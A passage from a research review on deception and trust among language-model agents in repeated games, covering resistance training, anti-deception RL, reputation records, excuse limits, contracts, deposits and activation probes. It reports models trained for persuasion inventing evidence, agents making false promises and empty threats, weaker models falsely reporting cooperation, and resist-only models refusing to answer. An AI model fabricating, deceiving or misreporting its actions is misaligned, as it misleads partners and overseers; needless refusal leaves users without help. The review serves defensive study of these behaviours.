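A model trained only to resist resembles a grim-trigger player that ignores every claim that a defection was an accident. It avoids some deception but can't benefit from honest messages. The resist-only models didn't get better at defending correct answers, partly because some refused to answer questions at all. On a separate test of resistance to misinformation, however, resist-only training did slightly better than balanced training, with 15% of the false claims adopted compared with 23%. The original model adopted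 61%.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined when a balanced model, the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, switched answers. They could predict whether it would switch with about 96% accuracy from the probabilities it assigned to its own answer and the proposed alternative. The partner's expressed confidence had no significant effect.

Such a listener should be well protected against the claim that scissors beat rock, because it already knows the right answer. It has no comparable knowledge about whether a partner will cooperate next round or whether the partner's last defection was an accident. To judge those claims, it would need to consider the partner's incentives and record, which it doesn't practice by answering trivia questions.

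Later work has had mixed results even with factual questions. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B similar balanced training on multiple-choice questions, then tested it with three misleading appeals in a row. On safety questions, the share of correct answers it abandoned fell from 94% to 14%, and it still accepted 70% of valid corrections. On general knowledge, it still abandoned 74% of its correct answers, down from 97%. Training it only to resist persuasion reduced that share to 7%, but it then accepted only 14% of valid corrections, compared with 89% after balanced training.

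The effect of training also depends on the model. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) trained models on examples of persuasion that had previously fooled them. After this training, GPT-4o-mini resisted 98.6% of attempts, Mistral 7B improved from 35.7% to 79.3%, and Llama models stayed below 14%.

Games with hidden motives come closer to what a conditional cooperator needs. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026), agents trained by playing games such as Avalon, in which some players hide which side they are on, became particularly good at inferring hidden roles from public discussion and predicting what others would do. Their social behavior changed in different ways depending on the reward.

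*CONSCIENTIA* (2026) trained agents over successive rounds in a simulated New York, where they had to reach destinations and decide whom to trust. Later versions cooperated better with their own side and needlessly refused help less often. But the version that arrived safely most often was not the one that reached its destination most often, so some trade-off between caution and completing the task remained.

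### Training speakers not to mislead

A cooperator usually can't choose how its partner was trained, but the developer of a widely used model can train it to mislead others less. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) bases its method on what the listener ends up believing. It measures how much the error in the listener's beliefs increases over a conversation, divided by the number of messages the speaker sent. This measure, called belief misalignment, also captures statements that are true but misleading. It matched human ratings of deception better than the four other measures tested.

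Abdulhai and colleagues applied the method to a seller trying to persuade a buyer to visit a house. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained with reinforcement learning to reduce misalignment had a misalignment score of 0.11, 77.6% lower than the standard instruction-tuned model's 0.49. Its average task reward was about a quarter lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53, though they describe the loss of task performance as insignificant. A simpler method, training the model to imitate a filtered set of conversations, reduced misalignment to 0.25 and left the reward almost unchanged at 0.52.

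The researchers tested this training only on the housing task, where the truth about every feature of the house is known in advance. In a repeated game, a promise becomes true or false only when the speaker acts. The same measure could compare what the listener expected with what the speaker then did, but the researchers did not try this.

Rewarding speakers for persuasion has the opposite effect. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models to prosecute historical London trials. The models received a fixed list of evidence and earned a reward for raising a simulated juror's belief in the defendant's guilt. Against an initially skeptical juror, they invented about one piece of evidence per trial before training and more than six afterwards. The 4-billion-parameter model raised the juror's belief by 0.49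 on a scale from 0 to 1 before training and by 0.86 afterwards.

Penalizing fabrication, coercion and similar tactics reduced their use by more than half. With these penalties, training made the models only about a quarter more persuasive, while the 4-billion-parameter model trained without them became about three quarters more persuasive. Wei and colleagues also trained models to recognize fabricated evidence. These models learned to do so almost perfectly, but they still used deceptive and coercive tactics about as often as before.

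Prosecutors trained against a neutral juror fabricated evidence in 73% of trials, while those trained against a skeptical juror did so in nearly all of them. A speaker that keeps learning may therefore respond to a more resistant listener by lying more, unless the listener also penalizes lying.

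## Protection through prompts, rules and lie detection

People who deploy a language model often can't retrain it, but they can change its prompt, the rules of the game, or the software that passes messages between agents.

### Warning the agent

The easiest measure is to warn players in the prompt that their partners may lie. No study appears to have tested such a warning in a repeated dilemma by comparing the same players with and without it.

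The closest evidence comes from agents that receive advice. Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, gave six recent models three kinds of task: finding a safe download among dangerous websites, choosing the best offer from listings that included a scam, and picking the code change that fixed a security hole. Another model, which knew the right answer, advised the agent. Agents succeeded about 71% of the time without advice, 91% with helpful advice and 31% with malicious advice.

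The agents could tell good advice from bad when asked. They rated each suggested action from −1 (entirely against the goal) to 1, and every model's average rating was negative for malicious advice and positive for helpful advice. Robinson and colleagues therefore built a "vigilance harness", which uses these ratings and Bayesian reasoning to keep a running estimate of how useful the adviser is. It compares that estimate with the agent's own ability before deciding whether to use the advice. The harness helped agents given malicious advice recover the performance they had without advice, and it kept most of the benefit of helpful advice. The researchers also tried prompts that made agents aware of the adviser's intentions.

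A cooperator in a repeated game has a harder job, because nobody tells it what its partner intends and it can't inspect a promise the way it can inspect code. But a designer could borrow the method by asking the agent, before it moves, how likely its partner is to keep its promise, and updating the estimate after each round. This would take extra model calls and is untested in these games.

Asking an agent to think first doesn't seem to be enough protection. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) found that step-by-step prompting was only a weak defense against persuasion, and less effective than built-in reasoning. In the stag hunt with a scripted liar, Qwen kept hunting stag even though the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

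### Choosing before reading

An agent could also commit to its move before reading its partner's message. A false promise about the current round would then arrive too late to influence that round, and the agent would read it alongside the partner's move that broke it. There seems to be no published test of this with language models.

Having agents read messages late would do little against apologies and claims of accident, because these are about the past. The agents in Tirapongprasert and colleagues' study already read each message one round late, and messages still made them more forgiving.

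Committing early would also give up much of the benefit of honest messages. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, four small open-weight models played ten-round games with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and none had instructions to lie. Exchanging messages before each move raised average earnings by 0.40 to 1.04 points per agent per round, depending on the game. Some of this gain probably came from stopping two of the models from switching moves so often. Without messages, they switched more than 90% of the time from one round to the next, and pairs of them often alternated together between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Models that don't switch this way might lose less without messages.

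A less restrictive version would have the agent write down a provisional move based on the record alone, then read the message and give a reason for any change. Players could still coordinate, and the log would record how often a partner's message had changed the agent's move.

### Showing a partner's record

An agent that sees past moves and messages can check whether players kept their promises, but it has to do the counting itself. Software could count for it and add a line to the prompt such as "This player has kept 4 of its 9 promises."

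Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, ran a similar test in a simulation where 20 agents running GPT-5-mini built industry and armies and could attack their neighbors. If they used up a shared biosphere, everyone lost. Each turn, agents announced whom they would attack next, if anyone. In some runs they also saw a summary of how well each neighbor's past announcements had matched its actions.

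The summaries barely changed how often agents misstated their plans, which they did in 44% of announcements when the prompt said nothing about lying and in 65% when it allowed lying. Most of these lies were empty threats or attacks on a different target from the one announced. Promising peace and then attacking, the closest equivalent to a false promise to cooperate, made up only 0.4% to 2% of announcements and became rarer when agents could see the summaries. The share of runs that ended with the biosphere exhausted fell from 13% to zero with the summaries, although the number of attacks hardly changed. These results suggest that such summaries help a group survive, but Bhandary and colleagues didn't measure how much liars gained at honest agents' expense.

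*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several rules and found that records of moves alone supported cooperation less than one might expect. Agents that changed partners every round and saw how each new partner had recently played achieved 32% of the possible gain from cooperation, compared with 59% for agents that kept the same partner. When the agents that changed partners also saw whom each partner had played against and how those players had behaved, the figure fell to 23%. Agents even cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history.

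Long records may do harm, since *The Memory Curse* found that longer recall erodes cooperation. In one of its three-player games, the agent that kept trying to sustain cooperation saw only two past rounds, while the other two agents saw up to 80. A short tally of promises might avoid this problem, but finding out would require comparing it with a full transcript.

Agents can also write the records themselves, though their judgment varies. The trust scores in Shi and colleagues' experiments were not always well calibrated. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) let agents share gossip about one another and added two attackers that always defected, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. Most models still earned more than the attackers, because capable agents compared reports and cooperated less with repeat defectors. Weaker models sometimes defected and then reported that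 they had cooperated.

A tally should count only promises the partner would have gained by breaking. Otherwise a partner could build a good record by keeping promises when little is at stake.

### The price of suspicion

A warning can do damage when there is no liar. El Mir and colleagues ran their four-player stag hunt without a scripted liar and restricted who could see whose messages. In a ring, each player saw only its two neighbors' messages. In a star, one player saw everything and the others saw only that player's messages. The prompts disclosed the restriction to half the groups and gave the other half no hint that any messages were missing.

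| | All messages visible | Ring | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation, restriction disclosed | 82% | 35% | 24% |
| Cooperation, restriction not disclosed | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Average payoff, disclosed | 7.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Average payoff, not disclosed | 10.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 |

In the ring, disclosure reduced each player's earnings by more than three quarters, even though both versions hid the same messages. El Mir and colleagues suspect that agents told about unseen players began to treat those players' intentions as a risk.

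But the prompts differed in other ways. The undisclosed version left out the number of players, so an agent in the ring might have assumed that its two neighbors were the whole group. It also removed the unseen players' past moves from the history, which hid any defection by them. Cooperation was lower with the disclosed prompts even when every message was visible, so some of the difference probably came from these changes in wording.

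The disclosed prompts also instructed agents to consider what unseen players might have said, and included the question "Is it safe to cooperate?" A designer might well use the same question to protect an agent from liars. The experiment can't isolate the question's effect, but the result is a good reason to test any warning among honest players first.

Suspicion did pay when there was a liar. With every message visible and the original prompt, the liar's partners averaged 1.5 points. In the disclosed star they averaged 2.6 if the liar was at the center and 2.2 if it wasn't, or about 2.3 if its position was random. So the more suspicious setting saved them about 0.8 points per round. Without a liar, it cost 5.7 points, because players averaged 2.3 instead of the 8.0 they earned with the original prompt. If x is the share of groups that contain a liar, the two effects balance when

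0.8x = 5.7(1 − x),

which gives x = 88%. This is only a rough guide, since the star also hid messages, and a single defector ruins everything in this stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma between two players, trust costs less to try. But mutual distrust can be expensive in other games too, as in the stalemate between GPT and Claude in the diner's dilemma.

### Limiting excuses

A rule about excuses can be much narrower than a general warning. Suppose an agent accepts at most one apology every k rounds and otherwise plays tit-for-tat. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 in a long game, the liar's best plan is to defect once every k rounds, apologize, and cooperate the rest of the time. It then earns

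(5 + 3(k − 1)) / k = 3 + 2/k

per round. The victim gets nothing in one round out of k and 3 in the others, so it loses 3/k per round compared with full cooperation.

A larger k protects the agent better but makes it harsher towards honest partners. After accepting an apology, the agent forgives nothing for the next k−1 rounds. If honest partners defect by accident in 10% of rounds, those k−1 rounds contain 0.1(k−1) accidents on average. The last column shows the share of honest accidents that the agent would punish.

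| One apology every | Liar earns | Victim earns | Honest accidents punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rounds | 4.00 | 1.50 | 9% |
| 5 rounds | 3.40 | 2.40 | 29% |
| 10 rounds | 3.20 | 2.70 | 47% |
| 30 rounds | 3.07 | 2.90 | 74% |

The liar always earns more than 3, so this rule limits the damage but leaves lying profitable. To deter a selfish partner, the agent would also have to demand compensation worth more than the 2 points the partner gains by defecting.

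Another rule uses the error rate. At 10%, an honest partner should have about three accidents in thirty rounds, and the chance of eight or more is

1 − Σ C(30, i) × 0.1^i × 0.9^(30−i), summed from i = 0 to 7,

or 0.8%. An agent could therefore stop accepting pleas at the eighth. It should count pleas of accident rather than all defections, because an honest partner may also defect on purpose to retaliate.

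An agent can catch a partner that pleads accident every round well before round thirty. An honest partner also has less than a 1% chance of reaching each of these limits: three accidents in the first five rounds, five in the first ten and seven in the first twenty. An agent that applied all four limits would wrongly condemn an honest partner at most about 2% of the time, and would stop believing a constant liar after three rounds.

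A liar could stay just under these limits by defecting seven times in thirty rounds. The liar would earn 104 points and the victim 69, when each could have earned 90. The count also depends on knowing the error rate. If accidents happened 20% of the time, an honest partner would defect by accident eight or more times in about 24% of thirty-round games. And if the chance of another round is 70%, the game lasts 3.3 rounds on average, which is too short for either rule to offer much protection.

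No published study appears to have tested either rule with language models. Software outside the model could do the counting, as the listening rule in S# did, and then tell the agent whether to consider a plea. That would be safer than asking the model to apply the rule itself, because a prompted version of tit-for-tat failed in the coin-splitting games.

### Contracts and mediators

With enforceable agreements, players don't need to judge whether a promise is sincere. Tewolde and colleagues compared several such rules across four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma, in which players gain by undercutting each other's price. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told every model to maximize its own points.

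In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. Suppose a contract requires anyone who defects to pay the other player 1.5. Against a cooperator, a player then gets 2 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. Against a defector, a player gets 1.5 by cooperating and only 1 by defecting, since the two payments cancel out. Cooperating is therefore better whatever the other player does.

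A mediator is a third party that moves on behalf of any player who delegates to it, following a plan that everyone can read in advance. For example, it might cooperate for both players if both delegate, but defect for a player who delegates alone. Someone who refuses to delegate then gets a payoff of at most 1, so both players do better by delegating. Unlike a tit-for-tat player, a player who delegates doesn't have to risk a loss in the first round to find out whether the partner will cooperate.

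The agents wrote the contracts and mediators' plans themselves. Each agent proposed one, then voted for the proposals it approved of, and the proposal with the most votes won. Each agent then decided whether to sign the contract or delegate to the mediator. A contract took effect only if everyone signed.

The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieved. The last column comes from a simulation in which better-performing models gradually replaced the others.

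| Rule | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None, single game | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Most of the models could design a working agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other player did. The mediators fell short mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate. Selection then favored models that handled the rules well, which explains the near-perfect scores in the last column.

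Total payoffs under contracts were high but unevenly divided. Gemini without reasoning achieved 114% of the gain that universal cooperation would have brought it, while Claude achieved 56% and GPT-4o 45%. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice". Even when contracts are enforced, a player can still agree to terms that are bad for it.

A persuasive liar might exploit that weakness by talking others into unfavorable terms. The experiment doesn't test this, because the agents exchanged formal proposals and none was told to deceive. Contracts and mediators also require someone trustworthy to see the moves and carry out the terms.

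### Deposits

A deposit is a simple kind of contract for a single promise. A player who promises to cooperate hands d points to a neutral party, who returns them if the player cooperates and gives them to the partner otherwise. Tewolde and colleagues tested conditional payments in general, not deposits specifically, but the arithmetic for deposits is easy.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who breaks its promise to a cooperator and forfeits a deposit of d points earns 5−d instead of 3, so a deposit of more than 2 points makes the promise self-committing. Both players have to post a deposit, because a player without one would still earn more by defecting if it were certain that its partner would cooperate.

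A larger deposit can also make the promise self-signaling. Suppose that without promises both players would defect and earn 1 each. A player who has decided to defect gains by making a false promise if 5−d is more than 1, so a 3-point deposit wouldn't deter it. If the deposit is more than 4 points, it does better to promise nothing. Only players who intend to cooperate would then post the deposit, which answers Aumann's objection.

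With deposits, the neutral party also doesn't have to judge whether a defection was deliberate. If trembles flip 10% of moves, a player who intends to cooperate loses its deposit in 10% of rounds, and one who intends to defect loses it in 90%. Breaking a promise to a cooperator is then unprofitable if the deposit is more than 1.9 points. If both players post the same amount, honest players' losses from accidents cancel out on average.

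The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a breach, which is easy for "I will cooperate in round 6" but hard for "I want us to work together." Players would have to state their promises in a fixed form, like the contracts that the Diplomacy agents enforced with sanctions.

### Detecting lies inside the model

The partner could easily judge a sender's claim that a move was an accident if it could see which move the sender had intended. Tirapongprasert and colleagues tried to recover the intended move from the sender's activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the activations from layer 32 of Gemma's 48 layers at the point where the model declares its move.

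The test covered 1,261 rounds in which deceptive agents had promised to cooperate. The probe had to separate agents that intended to defect from agents that had chosen to cooperate but defected by accident. Its score, the AUC, is the probability that it ranks a random example from one group above a random example from the other. A perfect classifier scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

| What the classifier used | AUC |
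|---|---|
| Activations | 1.00 |
| Facts from the prompt, such as past moves | 0.76 |
| The message | 0.65 |
| The agent's private written reasoning | 0.50 |

The perfect score does not establish that the probe detects an intention to deceive. The model was declaring "Defect" in one group and "Cooperate" in the other, so the probe may have detected only the move that the model was about to write. A stricter test would compare defections that followed a false promise with defections that the agent had openly announced.

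Only 25 of the 1,261 rounds were accidents, so even a probe that judges all 25 correctly could plausibly have a true error rate as high as 11% on such cases. The small number also weakens the result for written reasoning. The classifier trained on that reasoning had few accidents to learn from and looked only at single words and pairs of words, so a person or a language model reading the full text might have done better.

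A probe also needs access to the sender's weights. An agent playing against another company's model can't run one, so it would have to trust that company to run the probe and report the result honestly. A platform that hosts both agents could run one, but it wouldn't need to in a game like this one, because the software records each intended move before deciding whether to flip it. The platform could confirm an accident from its own log.
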